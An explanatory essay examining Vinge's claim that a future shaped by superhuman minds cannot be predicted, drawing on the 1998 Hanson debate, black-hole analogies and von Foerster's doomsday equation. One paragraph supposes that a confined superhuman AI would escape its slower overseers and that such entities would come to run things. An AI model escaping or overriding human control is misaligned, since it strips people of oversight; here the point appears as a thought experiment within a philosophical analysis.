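# Can we predict a future shaped by minds smarter than ours?

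## The claim and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology produces entities more intelligent than any human, and those entities then have a large influence on what happens. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term this meaning in a 1983 magazine column and developed the idea in an essay ten years later. He argued that people living before the singularity cannot predict what comes after it, because their models describe a world in which humans are the most intelligent beings.

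Someone can accept that the event will happen and still reject the claim about forecasting, so the two need separate names. The event is *the transition*. The *unpredictability thesis* is the claim that people living before the transition cannot usefully predict what comes after it. The *modeller* is whoever makes the prediction, whether a person, a research group or a machine, using whatever tools are available to them. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field.

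### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest use of the word "singularity" that Vinge knew of was by John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, a memoir by his friend, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He put quotation marks round the previous sentence, in which von Neumann worries that people may lose their present curiosity about science, but not round this one. The wording is therefore Ulam's, and he did not record which of the two men contributed what.

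Mathematicians call a point singular where a function stops behaving smoothly. However close one stays to an *essential* singularity, the function still takes every complex value, with at most one exception. It is hard to tell whether Ulam meant "essential" in this technical sense. His sentence is about the pace of ordinary technical change and does not mention thinking machines or forecasting. A page later, Ulam praised von Neumann's forecasting, saying he carried his knowledge of history forward by "a sort of analytic continuation" (a way of extending a function beyond the region where its formula first applied). Von Neumann guessed right about most of the political events that led to the Second World War, but the calamity he expected soon after it did not happen.

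In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made an argument about superhuman machines that Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Good never suggested that the outcome of an intelligence explosion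 would be unforeseeable, and he himself predicted that machines smarter than people would design still better ones.

Vinge added the idea that we would lose our foresight. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own non-fiction, describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the key lines. Vinge wrote that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach an intellectual transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, after which "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He added that this prospect already haunted a number of science-fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, so the thesis began partly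 as a working novelist's complaint.

Vinge gave the full statement at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. So that the date would not keep receding, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. At the transition, he said, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, has "our old models must be discarded" instead. The added word makes the claim milder, because someone who discards old models may still build new ones. Vinge did not comment on the change. Both versions keep a stronger passage about science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future"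 and whose most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable.

Five years later, Vinge had to defend these ideas against people who had thought hard about them. The economist Robin Hanson felt that talk about the singularity ranged so widely that it rarely examined any one topic critically. As *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes, he responded by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the futurist Anders Sandberg, and Vinge answered each of them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could continue the argument on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Most of the objections that later writers raised against the thesis appear in that exchange.

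### One word, three meanings

Bostrom complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, had used "singularity" to mean different things. He separated three meanings, which he called Verticality (extremely fast technological development), Superintelligence (the creation of minds greater than ours) and Unpredictability (a point beyond which we cannot know the future). He observed that Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but that it was unclear which belonged to the definition. If change became very fast and superintelligence arrived, but people had predicted the result rather well, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom regarded this as a question about words, though one worth settling. He thought it unfortunate that some people had built unpredictability into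 the definition, which leaves them unable to ask whether a singularity would in fact be unpredictable.

Later uses of the term divide along similar lines. Ulam's sentence concerns accelerating change. Good emphasized the feedback from intelligence to the design of intelligence. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers follows Good in *The Singularity*, defining a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Vinge emphasized the loss of predictability. He told the 1998 discussants that a "wall" or "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted to convey, by analogy with a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

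These come apart in practice. A very simple model of an intelligence explosion, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of the singularity, shows how. It appears in a selection of posts from the mailing list by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that at some date computers as capable as humans take over the research. They complete the first doubling in two years. Now they think twice as fast, so the same two years of thinking take one year by the calendar, the next doubling takes six months, and so on. The calendar times add up as

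2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so that speed goes to infinity four years after the computers take over. This is a singularity in the plain mathematical sense. It is also completely predictable: the modeller who accepts the assumptions can write down the whole curve in advance, including the date on which it blows up. Hanson doubted the assumptions. The human population had tripled since 1930, he pointed out, and the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration of feedback and never as a plausible scenario. Vinge, for his part, said several times in 1998 that he did not expect anything to become infinite, and called that implication probably the greatest weakness of the word.

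Very fast change could also come without superhuman minds. Bostrom imagined a world where only humans designed things, but with a mature nanotechnology that could build almost any structure atom by atom. He expected rapid progress there but no singularity. Vinge agreed, because he thought the design problems would grow so complex that progress levelled off. Superhuman minds would not necessarily bring very fast change, either. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, expected such minds to need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower institutions, and he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". So neither the speed of change nor the explosion is by itself evidence for the unpredictability thesis. The case for the thesis has to rest on the presence of minds greater than ours, which Vinge called the essence of his singularity.

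### The argument in steps

Vinge did not write his argument out as a list of premises. Reconstructed from his essays, it runs like this:

1. Technology will produce entities more intelligent than any human.
2. Those entities will largely determine what happens afterwards.
3. A modeller cannot represent what a mind smarter than itself will do.
4. Nobody can predict anything important about the period after the transition without representing what those minds will do.
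5. The modeller stays as it is.

*Therefore* the modeller cannot predict anything important about the period after the transition.

Vinge described four ways smarter entities could arrive: computers that become "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that a person and a machine count as one superhuman thinker, and biological improvement of the brain. He based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that they could be wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the machines of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Software might also fail to keep up with hardware. In 1998 Vinge considered a rule under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then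 bring the same modest gain, so exponential growth in hardware would improve software only linearly. Vinge did not assert this rule, but he ranked a failure to manage complexity second among the outcomes he thought likely. If such a failure kept smarter entities from arriving, the unpredictability thesis would have nothing to apply to, but it would not be refuted.

Vinge thought competition would lead to these entities running things. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he argued, so anyone who forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also didn't think people could keep such a mind locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one week of the masters' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape.

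Nielsen was unconvinced that greater intelligence brings control over everything people care about. Very intelligent people often show no interest in power, and there is a good case for calling either humans or bacteria the dominant species on Earth, since they compete for rather different things. Superhuman machines might likewise want something that humans are not using, in which case much of human life would continue as before and be about as predictable. Vinge conceded that the comparison with bacteria was good, and warned only that some "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in human territory. The thesis therefore applies only to the parts of the future that superhuman minds would control, which may not be all of it.

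The claim that we could not understand a smarter mind depends on a distinction in Vinge's 1993 essay. He called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it thinks like a human but much faster. No forecaster could keep up with such a mind, but a human with enough time could in principle follow each of its thoughts. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, running at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. He admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, and he supported this step of the argument only with analogies. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, he argued, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. He expected machines to run these simulations faster still, causing a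 change as great as the one from animals to us. The comparison may be suggestive, but it does not identify which facts about a smarter mind we would be unable to know.

That omission matters because the argument is valid only if "represent" has the same meaning in premises 3 and 4. If it means reproducing the mind's reasoning step by step, a lesser modeller very plausibly cannot do it. But it is much less plausible that all important prediction depends on it, since people constantly predict that an expert will succeed at a task they could not perform themselves. If knowing what a mind wants and roughly what it can do is enough to represent it, prediction surely does need something of that sort, but Vinge gave no reason why a human could not have it. Bostrom challenged this point, arguing that the first superintelligences will have human makers, who can be expected to influence what the machines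 value. A mind with great power over the world will tend to bring about what it values, so one could learn a good deal about the outcome from the values alone.

The last assumption is that the forecaster's intelligence stays the same. Several people on the mailing list objected by comparing the transition to a horizon, which recedes as a traveller advances. Michael Lorrey argued that people whose intelligence improves on the way to the transition will see correspondingly further ahead, so they will never reach a point they can't see past. Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better word for somebody who becomes greater than human, but he gave two reasons for keeping his own term. The human mind was innately flexible enough to cope with past horizons, and he doubted that this would be true of the coming one. He also wondered whether the traveller would still be the same person on arrival. A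 four-cell embryo that becomes a child has in a sense been enhanced, but few people would describe the change as an embryo getting a better view. This second reason concerns identity more than forecasting. Even if it is right, the improved forecasters would exist, and their predictions would be available to anyone able to follow them.

### How strong is the conclusion?

Critics and defenders of the thesis have often meant different things by "unpredictable". Suppose that superhuman machines manage most of the world's energy supply fifty years after the transition. The mildest version of the thesis is that nobody today can predict the machines' exact actions, such as the design they will choose for a given power plant on a given day. A stronger version is that nobody can predict the details, such as what kinds of plant will exist. A still stronger version is that nobody can predict broad features,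 such as whether the machines will use more energy than humans do now. The strongest is that nobody can even assign a probability to any of these possibilities. Each version implies the milder ones but does not follow from them, so evidence that nobody can predict a plant's design is not evidence that nobody can predict energy use.

Most forecasts concern uncertain matters, so Nielsen proposed that to predict is to give different possible futures unequal probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would, which was useful to know. By this standard, the fourth and strongest reading requires total ignorance, and a single justified departure from equal probabilities refutes it. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to suppose that no such departure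 was possible. He wrote that the laws of physics, at the least, rule out some futures.

The standard can be made exact with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting skill. For a yes-or-no question it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25 every time. Another, who says "70 per cent" about events that happen seven times in ten, averages

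0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

That is a small improvement that would help anyone who had to place many bets. On the strongest reading of the thesis, no method available before the transition can reliably score below 0.25 on events after it.

Another difficulty with total ignorance is that if one expresses it by giving every possible future the same probability, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers to whether humans will still exist a century after the transition, the chance of survival is one half. If one splits "yes" into survival in control, survival as dependants and survival in isolation, and gives all four outcomes equal weight, the chance rises to three quarters, although nobody has learned anything. A defender of the strongest reading does better to refuse to state any probability,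 though someone who has to make decisions may not be able to keep refusing.

The mildest reading of the unpredictability thesis avoids the problems that make the strongest hard to defend, but it may be trivial. Professional investors cannot say what a share price will do next week, yet nobody speaks of an opaque wall across next week. Investors know a good deal about how markets generally behave, and they use that knowledge to plan. A defender of the thesis must therefore claim more than that superhuman minds will do things we cannot foresee, because ordinary human crowds already do.

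Hanson (1998), in a July post titled *Re: The Singularity*, came close to defining what the thesis must claim. Predicting a later time B from a time A always gets harder as the gap between them grows. The thesis adds something distinctive only if there is a special time S such that predicting from before S to after it is harder than the length of the gap explains. A forecast from ten years before the transition to ten years after it should then be markedly worse than an ordinary twenty-year forecast. Hanson's correspondent had answered that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no better than a wind-up toy, and that gods are incomprehensible by definition. Hanson replied that there is a vast region between a wind-up toy and the incomprehensible, and that if incomprehensibility is part of what "god" means, somebody still has to show that there will ever be any gods.

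Vinge's own essays do not fit the strongest reading of the claim. He used the word "unknowable" and said he could offer only analogies for the weeks after the transition. But in the same essay he wrote that "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and he then made some guesses about that world's broad features. He wrote that humans might go extinct, that a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of cooperating parts, and that there would still be plenty of work for automation of merely human ability. He seems to have meant a more moderate claim, though he used the language of the strongest one.

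### What Vinge gave up in 1998

In Vinge's earlier conversations about the singularity, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-equivalent mind. Hanson's commentators largely did not dispute that possibility, and objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge conceded part of their objection, but he still found it very credible that progress in a superhuman world would, at the very least, differ in quality from past progress and be less knowable, which he called the "mild form of the claim". He opened his replies by summarizing his position in two statements: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

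Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He said his intuition still supported the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. One reason was that most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might have vastly more unconscious activity but a conscious part no deeper than a person's. It would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found fairly easy to imagine.

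Vinge's second, weaker statement is about understanding, while the original unpredictability thesis is about prediction, so someone could fully accept the statement and still reject the thesis. People often have one ability without the other. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing what caused them, and meteorologists today understand the atmosphere well but cannot forecast the weather a month ahead. Bostrom had made the same distinction in his comment. He argued that we might never grasp what it is like to live in a posthuman world, and that in this respect posthumans might be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish (Vinge's image). But this does not prevent us from usefully predicting much of what they do.

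In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and found it hard to object much to the refined wording. He suggested that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to envision. He considered Vinge radical for suggesting that the same degree of change could follow within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and he wanted to hear the argument for that speed. On 16 September, Vinge restated his two points and added that they left the form of the posthuman environment entirely open, but he gave little argument for the speed. In a reply that Finney and colleagues include, Hanson began "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

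That is a little unfair. If progress after the transition will be harder to understand than any past progress, then something special does happen at one particular time, which is what Hanson had asked for in July. Vinge left open how large the effect is and whether it extends to prediction. He withdrew his claim to have an argument for the older picture, but he did not really abandon the picture itself. Three days after restating his position, he wrote that the change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

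### What depends on the answer

Much of the heat in 1998 came from a practical worry. Bostrom pointed out that if people became convinced of complete unpredictability, they would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not anticipate how anything they did now would affect the world beyond it. A line of decision theory shows why. The value of an action *a* is the value of its effects before the transition, plus a sum over the possible outcomes *o* after it:

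value(*a*) = near-term value(*a*) + Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and V(*o*) is how good the outcome is. If the modeller has no grounds for thinking that any action makes any outcome more or less likely, the sum is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. Only the near term is left to decide by.

To restore the calculation, the modeller needs only some reason to believe that one action raises the chance of a good outcome more than another does. The modeller doesn't need to know whether that chance is 20 or 80 per cent. People can therefore be badly wrong about what the future will look like and still be right about which action is better. Vinge wrote in 1993 that humans, as the initiators, have the freedom to set initial conditions so that things happen in less harmful ways, though he compared the task to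 starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear.

A true claim can have unwelcome consequences, so Bostrom's point does not show that the thesis is false, but it does affect how people should act while the question is unsettled. If the future beyond the transition really is unpredictable, people who try to steer it waste only some effort, but if it is partly predictable, they may lose a great deal by giving up. So even someone who thinks the thesis is probably true has a reason to act as if it were false, unless the effort required is very great.

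Sandberg complained that the thesis shut down discussion. He distinguished a singularity as a prediction horizon from a singularity as "Transcension", the transformation of people into something wholly different and unknowable, and he called the latter idea the most dangerous. Too many discussions of it, he said, simply ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might end one by appealing to the will of God. Hanson took up the comparison and applied it to Vinge's own word "unknowable", which he wrote had become "a mental block" for a great many intelligent people. He added that some of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anyone who attempted an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

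Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about what superhumans might be like, despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He added that if the transition turned out to be gradual, it would be "a matter of life and death" for people to speculate about this.

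## The comparison with black holes

In 1983 Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. Later writers often compared it to the edge instead, and the two places set very different limits on what anyone can know.

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape, not even light. Its boundary is called the *event horizon*. Physicists describe black holes with general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. If one takes the theory literally, all the matter that has fallen in occupies a single point of infinite density at the centre, called the *singularity*.

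### The centre and the edge

The simplest black hole neither rotates nor carries electric charge. Its horizon has a radius r_s that depends only on its mass, and for the mass of the Sun it is about three kilometres. One number measures how strongly space and time curve at a radius r:

K = 12 r_s² / r⁶.

At the horizon r equals r_s, so K is 12/r_s⁴, which is finite. Halfway to the centre K is 64 times as large, and at a tenth of the horizon's radius it is a million times as large. As r approaches zero, K grows without limit. At r = 0 the formula requires dividing by zero, and nobody can extend the equations of general relativity any further.

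General relativity stops working at the centre of a black hole, but it works as well just inside the horizon as just outside it. The larger the black hole, the weaker the curvature at its horizon. The black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 has the mass of about 6.5 billion Suns, and at its horizon gravity stretches a falling body about ten thousand times less strongly than the Earth's gravity does at ground level. A traveller could cross that horizon without noticing. Light from outside would still reach the traveller, but no message the traveller sent would ever get out.

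*The Singularity*, a chapter of the American writer Stewart Brand's book *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), at first keeps the singularity at a black hole's centre separate from the event horizon at its edge. Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". This is also Vinge's comparison. Later in the chapter, Brand describes how people treat events some decades away as unknowable, and he places those events "beyond the imagined event horizon". A press account of Vinge's 1993 essay, which ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* reproduces, mistakenly refers to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole".

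### A theory that runs out

If the centre is the right comparison, human models of the future resemble general relativity: they work up to a certain point and then yield no predictions. Somebody who has crossed the horizon of a non-rotating black hole cannot steer round the centre, because it lies in their future. The theory sets a latest time of arrival, which for the black hole in M87 is a little over a day after crossing. A physicist who fell in could therefore work out when the theory would fail, but not what would come next. Vinge claimed to be in much the same position when he gave a range of dates for the transition and called what followed unknowable.

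The match is worse on how we know that the model will fail. Physicists know from calculation, because the theory's own equations give an infinite answer. A forecast of energy use or population in the 2040s normally contains no such infinity. Vinge inferred that human models would fail from the premise that a lesser mind cannot represent what a greater one will do, which the black hole illustrates but does not support.

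Physicists don't take the infinity at face value either. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, explains that "singularity" is shorthand for an unknown inner core, which a more accurate theory will describe without any infinity. He cites as a precedent an early model of the atom, in which negatively charged electrons circled a positively charged nucleus as planets circle the Sun. A calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. If the particles were points, the distance between them would fall to zero and their attraction would become infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms really are singularities, and over a few decades they built quantum theory, in which the electrons do not fall in.

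Hut applies the same reasoning to technology and says predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics. That is a good reply to anyone who expects progress to become infinite, but Vinge had said he did not expect this. Their views are otherwise quite close. Hut regards a singularity as a sign of an unknown new theory, and Vinge wrote that old models must give way to a new reality. They differ on whether humans could write the new theory.

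The atom is an encouraging example, because the people whose model had failed soon produced a better one. But they could experiment on atoms throughout, and they learned a great deal about what the new theory had to explain from the light that atoms give off. Nobody can make measurements at the centre of a black hole, and more than a century after Einstein published general relativity, physicists have not agreed on a replacement that works there. People living before the transition cannot observe what comes after it either, so they are more like the black-hole physicist than Hut's example suggests. Still, physicists lack that theory at least partly because they lack evidence, and nobody has shown that it would be too difficult for a human mind.

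### Knowing what lies behind a horizon

The other version of the comparison is that we receive no signals from after the transition, just as none come back across an event horizon. The same is true of any future time, including tomorrow. Forecasters reason from present conditions and from regularities that they expect to persist, which is how astronomers calculate an eclipse decades ahead. If missing signals made prediction impossible, they would rule out all prediction, and the transition would not be the special time that Hanson asked Vinge's defenders to identify.

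An event horizon also differs from the horizon at sea, which moves away as a ship approaches. In 1998 Lorrey described a horizon that recedes in the same way, although he called it an "event horizon".

Outside observers know a good deal about a black hole even though no signals reach them from inside it. They can find its mass from the motion of nearby bodies. Astronomers have tracked stars orbiting the black hole at the centre of our galaxy and calculated that it has the mass of about four million Suns. According to general relativity, three numbers (mass, electric charge and spin) fix everything about the outside of a black hole that has settled down. If one black hole formed from hydrogen and another from encyclopaedias, and the three numbers agreed, no measurement from outside could tell them apart, so observers can know the exterior completely without knowing what the black hole formed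 from.

Black holes show that we can know a system's broad features exactly while knowing none of its details. This gives critics of the unpredictability thesis little support, because black holes are extremely simple from the outside and there is no comparable theorem about a society of superhuman minds.

In another respect, the comparison makes the forecaster's problem look easier than it is. Because nothing escapes a black hole, the failure of general relativity at its centre does not affect predictions about the outside, and astronomers can calculate the orbits of those stars without any theory of the core. Superhuman minds, however, would act on the world that everyone else lives in, so whatever was unpredictable about them could make other things unpredictable too.

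Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects a technological singularity this century, used the comparison to argue against the thesis. In the *Epilogue* (Kurzweil, 2005) to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he grants that the difficulty is real. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second and the civilization of 2099 at 10⁶⁰, and asks how the brain could imagine what that civilization will think and do. He answers that we have drawn conclusions about black holes by thinking about them, though nobody has been inside one, and can gain meaningful insight into life after the transition in the same way. He adds that black holes are not perfectly sealed. They give off a faint glow, Hawking radiation, which many physicists believe carries information about the interior in coded form. This does not help his case, because nothing similar reaches us from the future.

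Kurzweil is right that we can know about a place we have never been. But physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have a theory that they tested outside, and they have no reason to think it stops applying at the horizon. His argument therefore works for whatever regularities continue through the transition. The laws of physics are an obvious candidate, and he uses them to estimate that the whole universe could support only about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. The figure is loose, since he mentions theories that would allow 10¹²⁰, but it is a claim about the world after the transition that we can make without understanding superhuman thoughts. His reply gives no reason to think that our knowledge of human behavior will carry over in the same way.

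Kurzweil's reply also addresses a weaker comparison than the one Vinge made. Kurzweil writes about the event horizon, where general relativity still works. Vinge chose the centre of the black hole, where the theory fails, so physicists' success in reasoning past the horizon does not help them there.

### Growth that reaches infinity

"Singularity" has a third meaning that needs no gravity. In mathematics, a quantity can grow in such a way that it passes every limit before a definite date. The simplest example is

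dx/dt = x², with x = 1 at time 0,

which means that the quantity x grows at a rate equal to its own square. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t − 1, so

x = 1/(1 − t).

The curve x = 1/(1 − t) reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no value at t = 1. Exponential growth, where the rate equals x itself, has the solution x = eᵗ, which is about 2.7 at t = 1 and enormous at t = 100, but finite at every time. An exponential curve keeps doubling at regular intervals, while 1/(1 − t) takes half a unit of time to double, then a quarter, then an eighth, so its infinitely many doublings all fit into one unit.

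The doubling times in Yudkowsky's story of computers that design faster computers exactly fit the curve x = 4/(4 − t), where x is speed relative to the start and t is time in years. On this curve, x is 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. The curve solves dx/dt = x² if time is measured in units of four years.

Writers on the subject often mix up the two kinds of growth. Hut's own example of a prediction that went too far is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. That growth is exponential, so it never reaches a singular point, however far one extends it. In one of the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate the next generation of chips, so the feedback that Yudkowsky described was not new. Sullivan expected this feedback to become stronger, but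 he saw no reason why the result should be explosive instead of exponential.

Both curves have feedback, so whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how strong the feedback is. If x starts at 1 and its rate of growth is x raised to the power 1 + *e*, where *e* is any positive number, then x reaches infinity at time 1/*e*. That is time 1 for *e* = 1, time 10 for *e* = 0.1, and time 100 for *e* = 0.01. With *e* = 0 the growth is exponential and x never reaches infinity. A forecaster who estimates the power from past data, with the usual errors, may be unable to tell whether a blow-up is near, very distant, or not coming at all.

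No physical quantity that people care about can become infinite, so a curve of this kind must stop describing reality some time before its final date. This may not be visible in the data beforehand. Suppose the true growth rate is x²(1 − x/1000) rather than x², which gives x a ceiling of 1,000. When x is 10, the extra factor is still 0.99, so the two curves are almost the same up to that point. Later, the x² curve runs to infinity while the other levels off at 1,000.

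### The population of the world on 13 November 2026

The date of a famous prediction of this type has just arrived. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

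Their starting point was an assumption about cooperation. In most species, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food and space. Human beings can communicate and form coalitions, so the authors supposed that a larger population would solve its problems better and grow faster in proportion to its size. As the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, sets out, this makes the rate of growth depend on a power of the population greater than one. Fitted to 24 historical estimates, the power came out very close to 2, which makes the model almost exactly the equation dx/dt = x². The resulting formula for the population N in year t is

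N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says the choice of a particular Friday was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his co-authors played up the precision, calculating that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the population would have been one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so the formula had a limit in the past as well as in the future.

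Critics wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). However, in a retrospective essay described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula consistently outperformed conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the population diverged from the formula in about 1993, halfway between the article's publication and its predicted doomsday.

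By 2020 the gap was huge. For the start of that year the formula gives

179 billion / 6.87^0.99 ≈ 27 billion,

and for the end of the year about 31 billion. The real population was just under 8 billion. For January 2026 the formula gives more than 200 billion, while DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the actual figure that October at around 8.3 billion. The margin of error cannot rescue it. If one moves the blow-up to the late end of that margin, in 2032, and leaves the rest of the formula alone, it still gives some 33 billion people for November 2026, four times too many. The date arrived, and what had broken down was the model.

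The fit had never determined the date very precisely. *End of the world in 2026?* is a web page with an interactive version of the model, where readers can try a blow-up around 2100 with a slightly different exponent. That curve also matches the historical figures reasonably well. A companion page, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit to growth of the kind that the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in the nineteenth century. With this limit, the curve still fits but no longer blows up.

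Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a little unfair, since the article itself argued that people could avert the catastrophe by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. MacEachern notes that the rate today is slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster and says that it was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to prompt people to act and to show that extrapolation from the past fails in systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The infinite population was thus a forecast of what would happen if past trends continued, which the authors hoped they would not.

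### Who could write the next model?

A forecaster in 1960 who trusted only von Foerster's formula would have faced something very like Vinge's opaque wall in November 2026. The limit came from that formula. Population models with a ceiling continue past that date, and Nautilus reports that the United Nations now expects a population of about 10 billion in 2100. The planetary model of the atom also broke down, and physicists solved the problem within a generation, but they have not yet solved the one at the centre of a black hole. In all three cases, a successful model had a limit of validity, and we cannot tell from the failure alone whether somebody will find a model that goes further.

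The population forecast does not refute Vinge, because it involved only people, who failed to foresee what other people would do and then corrected the mistake. He claims that the transition would be different because it would involve superhuman minds. In a passage that Brand quotes, characters in one of Vinge's novels call the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". A black hole illustrates that well, but it offers no parallel to their further claim that "those new models are beyond our intelligence". The equations of general relativity break down at r = 0 however clever the physicist is, and the breakdown has nothing to do with a greater mind. Support for the second claim would have to come from cases in which a lesser mind tries to understand a greater one.

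## The comparison with turtles and other animals

Imagine a turtle in a garden pond. It sees the owner of the house every day, but it cannot work out what she thinks about her job or her mortgage, and no amount of effort would help. People often conclude that we would be just as lost among superintelligent minds. As an argument, it runs:

1. A turtle cannot model human thought.
2. A superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to the turtle.

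*Therefore* we cannot model the thought of a superintelligence.

If this works, it supplies what the black hole could not, a reason to think that the new models would be beyond our intelligence.

Vinge preferred to compare us to a goldfish. More reprints his fullest version, from about 1997, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge said that if you brought Mark Twain to the present in a time machine, you could explain in a day or two how the world works, and Twain would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought Twain could catch up with all progress so far, but that progress after the transition would leave us in the goldfish's position. He made concessions to his critics in 1998 but kept the comparison. In a 2008 interview with Orban, also in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand their conversation,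 and that he probably believed more strongly than most people that nobody can see past the transition.

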